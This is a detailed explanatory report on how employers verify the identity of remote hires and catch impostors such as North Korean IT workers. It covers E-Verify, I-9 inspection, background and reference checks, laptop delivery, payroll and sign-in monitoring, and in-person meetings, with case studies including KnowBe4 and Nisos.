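Two services can both meet IAL2 but give an employer very different protection. A code sent by post is a reasonable obstacle to someone making thousands of applications from abroad, but the Americans who host laptops for North Korean teams could easily pass the code on. NIST acknowledges that family members and close associates can intercept the letter. An employer worried about impostor workers should therefore ask for a face comparison rather than accept any service that meets IAL2.

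### What transfers from banks to employers

The software banks use to check identity transfers fairly well to hiring, because validating a passport and matching it to a live face is the same technical problem whether the person wants a credit card or a job. However, most employers have no legal duty to make these checks before an offer, and a bank's other protections are harder to copy.

A bank can limit its losses while it is still unsure about a customer, for example by giving a new card a $500 limit. In Timoney's example, a fraudster builds up an account for a long time before disappearing with $25,000. An impostor hired at a salary of $100,000 earns that much in three months and may have access to confidential files from the first week. Cleaning up afterwards can cost more than the wages, as it did in the Knoot case.

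Banks can also draw on credit bureaus, which combine reports from many lenders, and can examine a customer's transactions for years after opening the account. An employer seldom learns that another company has rejected the same applicant or dismissed the same impostor. Many employers check identity once, then assume that whoever uses the account and laptop they issued is the person they checked.

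Employers have some advantages over banks. They receive far fewer serious candidates than a bank receives account applications, so they can spend an hour on each finalist. They also speak to the person repeatedly and see their work. Timoney says that many smaller banks still require customers to come in rather than verifying them remotely, and that others have shut their online application pages after a surge of fraudulent applications.

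None of the six steps stops people who willingly lend their identity to someone else, as the collaborators in the North Korean scheme do. They can pass with their own documents, face, phone and address, and they would also pass an in-person check at IAL3 if they attended it themselves.

Banks have a similar problem with money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts. A mule can pass every identity check because the account is theirs, so the bank has to look for unusual transactions.

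An employer can do the equivalent with face-matching software, comparing the verified selfie with a frame from each interview and later with a video call from the employee's first week. This would catch a lender who handed the job to someone else, unless the worker used a deepfake of the lender's face. The employer also has to keep the selfie until that call, with the applicant's consent. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (2024) tested five commercial products, and the providers in the study had to delete everything within 24 hours. Deletion protects privacy, but an employer who relied on such a provider and kept no picture would have nothing to compare with the person who started work a month later.

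## Work-authorisation, background and reference checks

Few employers match a selfie to a passport as banks do. More often they check whether the applicant may work in the country, has a criminal record, and earned the degree and held the jobs listed on the résumé. Most of these checks compare the applicant's claims with records about the person named, so an impostor who uses a real person's name and ID number is judged on that person's record.

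### Form I-9 and remote inspection

American employers must complete Form I-9 for everyone they hire. The new employee presents documents that prove identity and permission to work. A US passport proves both, but many people instead present a driving licence to prove identity and a Social Security card to prove permission to work.

According to training slides from Equifax (2025), employers must accept a document that reasonably appears to be genuine and to relate to the person presenting it. They also can't insist on a particular document, such as a passport, because that would break anti-discrimination law.

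A Federal Register notice (2023) has allowed employers who use the government's E-Verify service to inspect employees' Form I-9 documents remotely since 1 August 2023. According to NAFSA, an association for international educators, the employee first sends copies, then shows the same documents on a live video call. The employer notes the remote inspection on the form and keeps the copies. Cooley's *USCIS Launches New Form I-9, Alternative Procedure for Virtual Documentation Inspection* (2023) adds that employees can choose an in-person inspection instead, and that a representative such as a notary may inspect the documents for the employer.

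On a video call, the employer can't handle the card, and the face beside it may be a deepfake. An in-person inspection avoids both problems, but the employer should choose the representative who carries it out, because a neighbour suggested by the new hire may be an accomplice.

### What E-Verify compares

E-Verify compares the details on the I-9 with government records. It is voluntary for most employers, although federal contractors and employers in some states must use it. The Migration Policy Institute's *Employment Verification* reports that 14% of American employers took part as of June 2025.

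The employer enters the employee's name, date of birth, Social Security number and citizenship or immigration status. The service checks these details against Social Security records and, for non-citizens, against immigration records. If the details match, the employer usually gets an "Employment Authorized" result within seconds. If they don't, the employee can contest the mismatch.

E-Verify's *Photo Matching* lists four documents that also trigger a photo check: the US passport, passport card, green card and work permit. The employer sees the government's photo for that document and confirms that it is identical to the one on the document. This should expose someone who has put their own face on a copy of another person's passport.

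Under the E-Verify user manual, employers should compare the photograph E-Verify displays with the one on the employee's document, not with the employee's face. Comparing the document with the employee's face is part of the I-9 inspection. The check that the employee owns the identity therefore depends on one person's visual comparison, possibly over video.

An impostor can avoid photo matching by presenting a driving licence. According to E-Verify's *Driver’s License Verification*, more than 80% of employees prove their identity with a licence or state identity card. E-Verify can check whether a licence from most states is valid, but it has no access to licence photographs.

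### How often borrowed identities pass

The best estimate of how often E-Verify clears unauthorised workers is old. Westat's *Findings of the E-Verify Program Evaluation* (2009), a study for the US immigration authorities, examined about 1.7 million cases from April to June 2008. Westat estimated that E-Verify cleared 54% of unauthorised workers, mainly because of identity fraud. Investigators couldn't establish each worker's true status, so the figure comes from a statistical model, with a plausible range of 37% to 64%.

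Westat's estimates work out as follows for every 1,000 cases:

| | Cleared at first | Not cleared at first |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised to work | 931 | 7 |
| Not authorised to work | 33 | 29 |

About one worker in 16 was unauthorised before the check, and about one in 29 was among those who passed. The check initially stopped fewer than 1% of authorised workers, but foreign-born authorised workers were more than 20 times as likely as American-born ones to get a mismatch that they then had to resolve.

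The 54% figure probably understates a well-prepared impostor's chance of passing E-Verify. It covers all unauthorised workers, including those who made up a number or got a detail wrong. Westat says E-Verify is unlikely to detect someone who uses a real authorised person's information and has documents that look valid, so an impostor with both should pass nearly every time.

Since 2008, E-Verify has added photo matching for US passports and, in 2018, licence checks. But unauthorised workers have had years to learn which identities pass. Amy Peck, an immigration lawyer quoted in Flatwater Free Press' *‘Unintended consequence’*, says identity theft and borrowing rise as more employers use E-Verify, because an invented number no longer works.

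Later figures mostly describe honest workers' experience. According to USCIS, which runs E-Verify, a later Westat evaluation found that wrong initial mismatches had fallen from 0.7% to 0.3%. In congressional testimony calling for mandatory use of E-Verify, Jenks gives more recent results, in which the service confirmed 97.8% of cases almost instantly and 2.02% ended without authorisation. In Westat's 2008 data, about 3.1% ended that way. The fall could mean that fewer unauthorised workers apply to employers who use E-Verify, or that more of them borrow real identities.

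The most detailed later audit, the DHS Office of Inspector General's *USCIS Needs to Improve Its Electronic Employment Eligibility Verification Process* (2021), found that E-Verify cleared about 280,000 non-citizens without photo matching in the 2019 fiscal year, or 9% of all the non-citizens it processed. In many of these cases, E-Verify couldn't find the document, for example because the employer had mistyped its number, and skipped photo matching instead of sending the case to an official. System errors also led it to clear about 613,000 people without confirming that their licences existed. These are counts of missed checks, and most of the people involved may well have been honest.

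The auditors recommended that USCIS try to obtain licence photographs from the states. Licences still don't trigger photo matching.

After a 2025 raid on Glenn Valley Foods, a meatpacking company in Omaha, ICE, the immigration-enforcement agency, said about 70 workers there had used stolen identities, harming more than 100 real people. The company used E-Verify, which federal agents told its executives was "broken", according to Fortune (2025). The case can't be used to estimate E-Verify's error rate, because investigators chose the plant after an audit of its I-9 forms suggested fraud. Working in person every day also hadn't exposed these workers.

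Even NumbersUSA (2025), which supports E-Verify and campaigns for lower immigration, says the service was not designed to detect identity theft. People can lock their own Social Security numbers in E-Verify to stop others from using them, but few victims will know to do this in advance.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent American changes mostly concern paperwork and permission to work.

A newer service, E-Verify+, lets employees fill in the I-9 online and carry the result to later employers who use the service. This reduces typing errors, but an impostor who passes once might find the next job easier to get. The later employer still has to look at the documents, in person or on live video, according to the law firm Boardman Clark.

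The government has also expanded a report that tells employers when a current employee's work permit is no longer valid. Miller Mayer's *E-Verify Status Change Report Expands* explains that the employer must then recheck the person's permission to work, but not their identity documents. Someone working under a citizen's stolen identity would not appear in the report, because they have no work permit.

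Enforcement has become stricter too. Foley's *DHS Expands E-Verify Status Change Report and Substantive I-9 Violations* reports that ICE can now fine employers for more kinds of I-9 error without first letting them correct the form, including for a missing date of birth. *Trump admin targets federal contractors with $53B in E-Verify crackdown* (Betz and Mizell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the government flagged 1,579 federal contractors for possible gaps in their use of E-Verify. Wider use of E-Verify should catch more invented numbers, but it won't catch many more impostors who have complete stolen identities.

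### Right-to-work checks in the United Kingdom

British employers must check a worker's right to work before the job starts. Employers who do this correctly have a defence against a fine if the worker turns out not to have that right.

Since 2022, employers have been able to use a certified digital provider to check the right to work of British and Irish citizens with valid passports. The provider validates the passport and matches the applicant's face to it. Most foreign workers instead give the employer a code for the Home Office's online service, which displays their photograph and any limits on the work they may do. The employer can also inspect original documents.

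With both digital methods, the employer must check that the photograph shows the person who is going to do the work. British checks therefore test whether the identity belongs to the worker more directly than E-Verify does. But the employer may do this over video, where a deepfake could pass, and the check doesn't stop the identity's rightful owner from giving the job to someone else afterwards. Food-delivery companies have had riders who pass the check and then rent out their accounts.

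In September 2025 the British government announced a digital ID that people would need in order to prove their right to work. In January 2026 it dropped the requirement to use that ID but kept its plan to make the checks digital. Digital checks would make forged paper documents less useful, but they wouldn't stop people from willingly lending their identities to others.

In Singapore, after an employer applies for a foreign professional's work pass, the worker usually has to register fingerprints and a photograph in person to receive the card. This check doesn't help an employer whose remote applicant claims to be a citizen.

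### Criminal-record checks

In the United States, an employer usually buys a criminal-record check from a background-screening company. The company uses the applicant's Social Security number to find past names and addresses, then searches court records in those places by name and date of birth. A database search takes minutes, but a court clerk may need several days to find a paper file. In the United Kingdom, the Disclosure and Barring Service searches police records, and a basic check can take up to about two weeks.

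A clean criminal-record check means the searcher found no convictions under the name and details supplied. If an impostor uses the identity of someone with no convictions, the check comes back clean whatever the impostor has done. In 2024, the security-training company KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker whose background check came back clean because the identity belonged to a real American.

Fingerprint checks would tie the criminal-record search to the person who gives the prints. American law allows or requires them for some jobs, including many in schools and banks. But an impostor whose prints aren't in police files would still get a clean result, and the FBI has found North Korean teams paying Americans to give fingerprints on their behalf.

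Searches by name can also harm honest people, since two people may share a name and date of birth. An applicant should have the chance to explain or correct a record before the employer acts on it.

### Degrees, past jobs and invented references

To check a degree, an employer or screening company asks the university or a central register, such as the National Student Clearinghouse in the United States. The register compares the name, date of birth, degree and dates with its records, often within minutes. A foreign university may take weeks to reply, or may not reply at all. WSGR, an American law firm, says North Korean workers pair local addresses with foreign degrees for this reason.

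Some large employers send payroll data to a central database that can be used to verify past jobs, while others answer enquiries through their human-resources departments. Many confirm only dates and job titles. Small companies may take days to respond, and companies that have closed can't respond at all.

These checks catch impostors better than their reputation suggests, because many impostors don't copy the life of the person whose identity they use. The North Korean workers studied by Flare and IBM X-Force rewrote their assigned résumés to fit their own skills. If such a worker adds a degree or job that the real person never had, the school or employer will have no record of it.

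An applicant can get around a reference check by supplying a fake referee. The phone number on the résumé may reach an accomplice who praises the applicant's work, and a chatbot can write a convincing reference letter. *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud*, by Fisch, Junck and colleagues, advises employers to confirm jobs and degrees directly with the companies and universities, without using contact details from the candidate. WSGR gives the same advice. To check a job, the employer might find the listed company's main number in an official register or on its established website, then call and ask for the human-resources department.

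Independent contact doesn't help if the company is a shell, like those in the Wang case, because its website and main number will lead to the same accomplice. An employer can check when the company was registered and whether it has filed accounts, had customers or employed other people whom the employer can contact. A company registered in 2025 can't have employed someone since 2019 unless it took over an older business. Real start-ups can also have little recorded history, so doubts about a company are a reason to ask for other evidence, such as tax records or a second past employer.

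### One impostor, five checks

Suppose an impostor applies as Alex Reed, a real accountant from Ohio with a degree, six years at one firm and no criminal record. The impostor has Reed's date of birth and Social Security number and claims Reed's career as their own. For the I-9, the impostor has a forged Social Security card and a forged Ohio driver's licence with Reed's details and licence number but the impostor's photograph.

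| Check | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I-9 inspection on video | The documents with the inspector's idea of a genuine one, and the licence photograph with the face on screen | Passes if the forgeries are good |
| E-Verify | Reed's details and licence number with official records | Passes |
| Criminal record | Reed's name and date of birth with court records | Passes |
| Degree | Reed's details with the university's records | Passes |
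| Past employer, contacted independently | Reed's dates and job title with the firm's records | Passes, unless someone who knew Reed sees the applicant |

Four of the five checks consult true records about Reed, so an impostor who passes one is much more likely to pass the others. The fifth depends on the quality of the forgeries. Because the errors are correlated, if each check missed half of all impostors, more would pass all five than the roughly 3% expected from independent checks.

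Other impostors would get different results. If this one had presented a forged passport instead of a licence, photo matching would probably have exposed the false photograph. Sam, the Federal Reserve's invented copywriter, would fail E-Verify for the same reason he fails eCBSV, which banks use to check Social Security details. If the real Reed had lent the identity and attended the video calls, the impostor would have passed all five checks, even if a former manager had joined one of the calls.

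With the applicant's permission, the employer can make the last check much stronger by asking Reed's former manager to join a short video call or look at a picture from the interview. A screenshot exposed The Markup's impostor in this way after a reference had failed to do so. Some managers will have left or will refuse, so being unable to arrange this doesn't show that the applicant is lying.

### When employers may make these checks

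American employers can ask applicants early on whether they have permission to work, and can contact universities and former employers before making an offer. If they use a screening company, federal law requires them to get the applicant's written permission, and to give the applicant a copy of the company's report before rejecting anyone because of it. Many states and cities forbid questions about criminal records until later in the process, often until after a conditional offer.

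E-Verify has to come later still. Employers may use it only after the person has accepted the job and completed the I-9, and must open the case within three business days of the first day of work. But at least 27 of 108 employers that Westat visited had submitted at least one job applicant too early.

According to E-Verify's training tutorial, *Phase 1A*, an employer can't dismiss someone just because a mismatch is pending. The employee has eight working days to contact the relevant agency and may keep working while it investigates. An impostor flagged by E-Verify could therefore have access to the company's systems for several weeks. British employers can finish the right-to-work check before they send a new hire a laptop.

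For a remote job in the United States, it makes sense to contact a past employer while choosing among finalists. The law allows this at that stage, and the hiring company may find someone who knows what the real person looks like. The company should start with a former workplace, because a call to the current one could get an honest applicant fired.

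## Controls between the offer and the first months of work

Once someone accepts a remote job, the employer can collect evidence that doesn't depend on the résumé or on records about the person it names. The employer needs an address for the laptop and an account for the wages, and sign-in records show when and from where the person logs in.

There are also far fewer people to check after an offer. *People, Process, Personas*, a report by the investigations company Nisos, describes a North Korean group whose 22 workers sent 166,893 applications in about nine months and received 76 job offers, or about one for every 2,200 applications. Checks at this stage would have had to cover only those 76 offers, rather than every application.

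### How KnowBe4 caught an impostor

In 2024, KnowBe4 hired a North Korean worker as a principal software engineer after a background check and four video interviews. *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) reports that staff confirmed during the interviews that the person on screen matched the photograph in the application. The applicant had supplied that photograph, so the match didn't show who owned the identity.

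The references were also positive, although KnowBe4 had contacted the referees only by email. *North Korean IT Worker Threat* (Sjouwerman, 2024) adds that the identity document belonged to a real American but had its photograph replaced, and that the company has no reason to think the interviews involved a deepfake.

Grimes's *North Korean Fake Employees Are Everywhere!* gives the fullest account of what followed. The new hire persuaded KnowBe4 to send the laptop to an address that wasn't in the application. The new hire switched it on and, at 9:55 pm on 15 July, tried to install password-stealing software, first from a USB device and then from a server on the local network. Security software blocked both attempts and alerted KnowBe4's security team, which contacted the new hire to offer help.

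The worker said the alerts came from trying to fix a slow router, avoided a voice call and then stopped replying. The team cut the laptop off from the company's network at about 10:20 pm, 25 minutes after the first alert. A slow router doesn't explain password-stealing software, though declining a work call at ten in the evening proves little.

The security team made contact because of activity that would have been alarming from any employee, not because it suspected an impostor. Grimes says most North Korean workers simply do the job, and they would not have set off this alert.

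KnowBe4 has since trained its recruiters to recognise common signs of fraud, begun checking references by phone, and changed how it delivers laptops. It has also decided to replace its identity-checking provider with one that matches faces to documents.

### Where the laptop goes

An employer should send equipment only to an address it has already linked to the new hire, or hand it over in person. KnowBe4 (2024) first said it would send laptops in the United States only to a nearby UPS shop that asked for photo ID. By October 2024 it also allowed delivery to the address on the application. That option is weaker because an impostor can put a helper's address on the application. Grimes expects impostors to do this now that employers look for late changes of address.

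Sjouwerman's claim that the new delivery rule would have prevented the incident is doubtful, because Grimes reports that the people who receive laptops often carry a false ID with the new hire's name and their own photograph. A shop assistant can check that the ID matches the person holding it, but cannot tell whether that person attended the interviews. A member of the employer's staff should therefore compare the person collecting the laptop with a picture from the interview, either at the handover or on a video call.

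Honest people also ask for deliveries to other addresses because they have just moved or are staying with a sick relative, and impostors give the same reasons. The employer can ask for proof of the new address or offer a supervised collection without treating the request as fraud.

### What a security key proves

A security key is a small device that stores a secret needed to sign in, so a stolen password alone is not enough. Amazon requires a key, a PIN and a computer it already trusts, according to *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (Kell, 2025).

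KnowBe4 had also sent its impostor a security key, which made it harder for outsiders to break into the account but didn't stop the impostor from using it. To connect the login to the person it hired, an employer has to check that person's identity before giving them the key directly. Even then, someone who has lent their identity to another person can pass the key on to them.

A missing key is weak evidence of fraud, because honest employees lose keys, break them and leave them at home.

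### Whose account receives the wages

Before the first payment, the employer should confirm that the payroll account is in the worker's name. In Britain, the Confirmation of Payee service lets a payer compare the name they enter with the name on the account. The check would expose a helper who receives the wages in their own name.

Checking that the name on the bank account matches the worker's wouldn't expose an account that someone opened with a stolen identity. Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet* reports that helpers may open a bank account for the worker or lend their own. When the names match, the employer is relying on the bank's identity check, which may have failed. Microsoft adds that workers have paid accomplices to stand in for them when an employer wanted to confirm bank details face to face.

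Names can also differ for innocent reasons, such as a recent marriage or a different spelling when converted from another alphabet. A contractor may want payment sent to their own company. A bank letter or company record should settle most of these cases.

### What a new employee can reach

KnowBe4's new hires spend at least a week in training, with access to email, messaging, video calls and a training system that contains no real customer data. The impostor therefore never had access to the company's code, private networks or customer records.

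Restricting a new hire's access protects data, but the employer still pays wages to an impostor. An impostor who expects to last three months can wait out a week of training, so the employer should require another check, as well as a waiting period, before granting wider access. For example, a manager could ask the new hire to explain some of their recent work on camera.

A new engineer who asks for more access in the first week may just want to get started. If the employer treats every such request as suspicious, it will slow down its most eager staff.

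### Watching sign-ins and devices

After the first day, the employer can watch for signs that someone else is using the laptop or that the worker is somewhere unexpected.

| What the employer notices | How an impostor could cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remote-control software on a new laptop | A worker abroad operates a laptop in a helper's home | The IT department installed it, or the employee uses it to reach another computer |
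| "Impossible travel": sign-ins too far apart for anyone to have made the journey | The worker switches between connections in different countries | A VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from elsewhere |
| Changed bank details | A different helper now collects the wages | The employee has changed banks |
| One phone approving sign-ins for several employees | One person is working under several names | Colleagues share a device |
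| Most activity outside office hours | The worker lives in another time zone | The employee looks after children during the day |
| A delay in typing | Keystrokes travel from another continent | A poor connection |

In April 2026, Microsoft described how a North Korean group uses Workday, a common platform for recruitment and personnel records. Before anyone was hired, several outside accounts sent the same requests for vacancies, applications and questionnaires in a repeating pattern. Honest applicants send these requests too, so the evidence is the repetition across accounts.

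Once hired, one of these workers signed in and set up payroll from internet addresses that Microsoft had already linked to the group. Microsoft also saw a jump in impossible-travel alerts for such employees, including a new hire who triggered them frequently in the first two months.

Looking for known addresses won't catch a team that has moved to new ones. Microsoft, which sells the monitoring software, doesn't say how many honest new hires triggered the same travel alerts, so an employer can't tell from its findings how often an alert would be right.

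Software that learns each employee's habits can mistake an impostor's routine for normal behaviour. In a case that the security company LevelBlue handled, an employer hired a remote worker on 15 August 2025, and over the next few days its monitoring software learned to treat the worker's sign-ins from China as normal. A sign-in from St. Louis, Missouri, triggered an alarm on 21 August. The next day, another sign-in matched a VPN service that North Korean workers often use, and the employer closed the account on 25 August.

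By then the worker had spent ten days in a job involving sensitive customer data, according to Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip*. Luu, a LevelBlue engineer, reports no evidence of data theft. If the employer believed the worker lived outside China, comparing the location of the first sign-in with the worker's home address would have alerted it sooner.

Working hours can mislead too. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) describes three employees who presented themselves as Chinese nationals. Less than half of their activity fell within expected business hours, and their activity peaked at midnight UTC. That is 9 am in Pyongyang, but it is also 8 am in Beijing, when a real Chinese employee might be starting work.

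The security company Huntress, which investigated that case and four others, found stronger evidence in identity documents. Two employees of one company had submitted photographs of the backs of their identity cards, and matching damage showed that both photographs were of the same card. An employer that examined each new hire separately would have missed this. The five suspected impostors worked in IT, in sales and marketing, and in medicine, so employers shouldn't limit these checks to programmers.

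Amazon found an impostor by measuring typing delay. ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the contractor's keystrokes arrived more than 110 milliseconds late, compared with several milliseconds for a typical remote worker in the United States. A signal takes about 50 milliseconds to travel 10,000 km through optical fibre, or 100 for a round trip, so the delay is plausible for someone in East Asia. Such a delay is a reason to investigate, but doesn't establish where the person is.

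The FBI says no single sign reliably identifies North Korean workers, and recommends several layers of checks throughout employment. Requiring two signs before flagging someone reduces false alarms but misses more impostors. Suppose eight of 1,000 remote employees are impostors, and travel alerts flag six of them along with 50 honest people. If half of the flagged impostors and 2% of the flagged honest employees also have unapproved remote-control software, requiring both signs would leave three impostors and one honest person on the list, but miss the other five impostors. More honest people would remain if both signs often had the same innocent cause, such as a business trip on which someone controls their office computer from a hotel.

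### When someone loses a password or key

A reset could let an impostor take over an account after someone else has passed the identity checks. For example, the worker could report a lost key and ask for a replacement to be sent to another address. Before issuing one, the help desk should compare the person on a live call with the picture from the original identity check, and apply the same delivery rule as for the laptop.

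Resetting a password may not remove someone who is already signed in, because their sessions can remain valid afterwards (Agarwal and Jamodkar, 2025, *Microsoft Defender Experts Disrupt Jasper Sleet’s Insider Access Campaign*). The IT department should end those sessions too.

Most people who ask for a reset have forgotten a password or broken a phone. Some of them will fail the face comparison, so the help desk needs another way to verify them, such as a call with a manager who knows them.

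### How Nisos found a laptop farm

Nisos exposed an impostor before giving them any access to its systems. The person had applied in June 2025 for a remote job as a lead AI architect. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) reports that the résumé repeated parts of the job advert, and that three other résumés under the same name gave conflicting details of the person's education and employers. Nisos made up a recent hurricane in Florida, where the applicant claimed to live, and asked about it during the interview. The applicant answered that the hurricane had brought only minor rain and wind.

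Nisos pretended to go ahead with the hire and asked the applicant where to send a laptop. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* says the address differed from the one on the résumé and had no connection to the real Floridian whose identity the applicant was using. The company sent a specially prepared laptop there, and its camera showed what looked like a closet full of devices. Nisos found about 40 devices on the local network. Of these, 20 were part of a laptop farm, where a helper keeps employers' laptops running for workers abroad.

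The workers controlled the laptops through PiKVM, a small device that plugs into a computer's display and keyboard ports. It works even before the operating system starts, so an employer that looks only for remote-control programs can miss it. KnowBe4's impostor had used a similar device. Huntress found traces of PiKVM in laptops' records of connected USB devices, so employers can check those records too. Okta warns that employees may have harmless uses for the kinds of device it has linked to these schemes.

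Most employers lack the expertise and legal advice to send out a laptop as bait. But they can ask for the delivery address before sending anything, and compare it with the application and with records about the person the applicant claims to be.

### What these controls miss and what they cost

Most monitoring can detect an impostor only after the employer has granted access, so restricting what new hires can reach matters even when detection is fast. KnowBe4 needed 25 minutes, but the healthcare case involved suspicious sign-ins across six months of records.

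Nobody knows how many impostors these controls miss, because the published cases involve people who were caught. More than a dozen companies contacted KnowBe4 within weeks of its announcement to say that they had hired or attracted North Korean applicants, and many asked for anonymity. In SC Magazine UK's *The Evolution of North Korea*, KnowBe4's security chief, Brian Jack, says the people behind these schemes count on companies to handle incidents quietly. Microsoft reports that some employers considered such workers among their most talented staff, so good performance isn't evidence that an employee is genuine.

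Lent identities remain hard to detect at this stage. In one arrangement that Nisos found, an American poses as the employee while a North Korean worker does the job, and the two probably split the pay equally. Remote control of the laptop or a conversation about the work may still expose the arrangement. Grimes suggests repeating technical questions from the interview. Kell reports that impostors at Amazon wrote much worse code in the office than at home, though an honest programmer might also work less well in a noisy office.

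An employer may record the location, hours and even typing of every remote employee to catch a few impostors. Employers can also suspect immigrants unfairly. Grimes lists a heavy accent combined with an English-sounding name as a warning sign, but Sjouwerman, writing for the same company, says neither race nor accent indicates a threat. Many American citizens were born abroad, so an employer should look instead at evidence such as the delivery address.

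The response to an alarm affects honest staff too. KnowBe4 asked the employee what had happened, which gives an honest person an immediate chance to explain. Microsoft recommends that a small team investigate discreetly so that the suspect and any accomplices don't find out. This gives investigators time to find connected accounts, but an impostor may keep access in the meantime, and an honest employee may remain under suspicion without knowing it.

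## In-person checks and digital credentials

Sign-in alerts and deepfake detectors help only when something looks wrong. An employer can instead ask for something that software can't produce, such as the applicant's physical presence or a signature made with a secret key.

### Employers that have gone back to meeting candidates

Some companies are returning to in-person interviews to make sure candidates are real, according to an August 2025 Wall Street Journal article cited by Biometric Update. The article mentions Google, Cisco and McKinsey. McKinsey asks its hiring managers to meet a candidate at least once before making an offer. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said the company wants at least one in-person round to check that candidates know the fundamentals, so Google may be as worried about AI help as about impostors.

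Moczadło, the interviewer whose applicant refused to put a hand in front of his face, now pays candidates to spend at least one full day in the office before he hires them. He told Fortune that not everyone can afford to be so careful. *Face-to-face interviews urged amid threat of North Korean posers* (Tilo, 2026) reports that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre also recommends face-to-face interviews, but adds that they can't be the solution for every remote job.

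None of these examples includes a count of the impostors it stopped. An employer could measure the effect by announcing an in-person meeting in a randomly chosen half of its adverts and comparing how many fake and honest applicants drop out of each half. Opinion surveys are a poor substitute. Nearly seven in ten hiring professionals told Software Finder that they would support mandatory "live only" interviews, but those could include video calls, so the figure doesn't show how many support meeting in person.

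### The Tokyo applicant

The best-documented case of an in-person attendance requirement ending a suspected deepfake interview involved a Tokyo applicant who impersonated an IT executive. A logistics start-up interviewed him online for an engineering job on 4 March 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1421*. His English résumé, sent through a Japanese talent platform, listed Japanese as his native language.

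Asia Today's *‘Fake Applicants’ with AI-Made Faces… Infiltrating Japanese IT Company Interviews* (2026), citing the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, reports that the applicant said he had grown up in the United States, spoke poor Japanese and wanted to work entirely remotely from abroad. When the interviewer said the job required commuting, he excused himself and ended the call after about two minutes.

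The interviewer became suspicious and opened the business profile listed on the résumé. It belonged to Kenbun Yoshii, the head of a Tokyo software company, whose education and career matched the résumé. Yoshii watched the recording and concluded that someone had used AI and his public pictures to imitate him. Yomiuri then asked three organisations to analyse the video, and their verdicts ranged from possibly AI-generated to almost certainly forged. The analysis showed an unnatural edge between the forehead and hair, eyes that were briefly misaligned, and a mouth that didn't match the voice.

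*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* argues from this case that information outside the video protected the company. That fits the order of events, but the company hadn't designed the commuting requirement as a security check. An honest applicant living abroad might have ended the call for the same reason. The applicant also lost very little. After Yoshii asked for information online, many people replied that someone with the same name had applied to their companies too.

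### Stand-ins who come to the meeting

The FBI's joint alert of July 2026 urges job platforms to strengthen their identity checks, for example through in-person interviews. It also warns that North Korean workers increasingly use stand-ins who attend interviews and "even establish in-person contact" to win an employer's trust.

The advice and the warning are compatible. For an in-person meeting, an impostor must find someone willing and able to attend, which is harder than running a face-swap program. But such help may be cheap. *北, 서방 IT기업 위장취업 위해 외국인 대리면접까지* (Hong, 2026) relays an NBC News report that North Korean teams offered some Iranians $500 a month to take interviews, about 6% of the monthly pay from a $100,000-a-year job. The security company Flare counted at least 14 Iranian recruits since 2024, at least two of whom received offers from American companies.

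Stand-ins do most of this work on video, although some also meet company staff. According to Hong, some employers now ask interviewees to make various movements or to criticise Kim Jong Un. An Iranian stand-in using their own face can do both. That person would find it much harder to get to an office in Chicago, so the team would probably need a local helper.

The New Zealand case shows that such helpers exist. A North Korean worker used forged identity documents and a local address to get a contract with a large company, and recruited a New Zealand citizen to receive and operate the laptop. After the company ended the contract and refused to pay, the worker threatened to publish commercially sensitive information. A face-to-face interview might have deterred the helper, but the helper might also have attended with a forged document carrying their own photograph.

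A meeting therefore helps only if the employer checks that the same person appears at the other steps.

| Compare the person at the meeting with | Whom this catches | Who still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| The photograph on the identity document | Someone using another person's unaltered document | An owner who has lent the identity, or someone with a good forgery |
| The recorded interview | A helper who attends only the meeting | A stand-in who attends both |
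| The person on calls after the start date | A stand-in who leaves once the job begins | A stand-in who keeps attending calls while others do the work |

McKenzie (2026), in *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations*, describes a real case of the last arrangement. McKenzie joined a North Korean team's online workspaces and followed a new recruit whose job was to be a "caller". The team chose her for her spoken English. She had no technical skills and had never been interviewed for a job, yet within days she was on a call with a client's chief executive. Other members did the technical work. This is one investigator's account of one team, but she would have passed every face comparison in the table. A paid day of work in the office would have been a better test, because she would have had to do the work herself.

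Comparing faces by eye is also less reliable than it feels. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. Interviewers are unlikely to do better, so it makes sense to run face-matching software on a picture taken at the meeting, with the applicant's consent.

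### Notaries, post offices and local partners

An employer that can't fly candidates in can pay someone nearby to meet them. Deutsche Post's Postident service lets companies send German customers to a post office, where a clerk checks their identity document and passes the details to the company. Elsewhere, an employer might use a notary, a recruitment agency's local office or a business partner.

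These services usually confirm that somebody with a suitable document appeared, and the employer receives a name and a signature. The employer still can't tell whether the person at the counter is the person in the interview. To solve this, the applicant can join a short video call from the partner's office, with the partner's employee in the picture. The interviewer can then recognise the applicant, while the employee confirms that the face on the screen belongs to the person in the room.

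The employer should choose the partner itself, as it should the representative for a Form I-9 inspection. It should also require the meeting to be in person, since many American states let notaries work over video. A clerk may still miss a good forgery, especially of a foreign document they seldom see.

### How a signed credential works

A digitally signed credential is a file in which an organisation vouches for facts about someone. That organisation, which might be a licensing authority, is the issuer. The holder is the person with the credential on their phone, and the verifier is the employer.

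1. The holder's phone creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key in protected hardware and sends the public key to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks who the person is, puts their details and public key into the credential, and signs it with its own private key.
3. The employer asks for particular details and sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The holder approves the request. The phone sends the details with the issuer's signature, and signs the random number with the holder's private key.
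5. The employer checks the issuer's signature using a public key from a trusted list. It then checks the signed random number against the public key inside the credential, and looks up whether the issuer has cancelled it.

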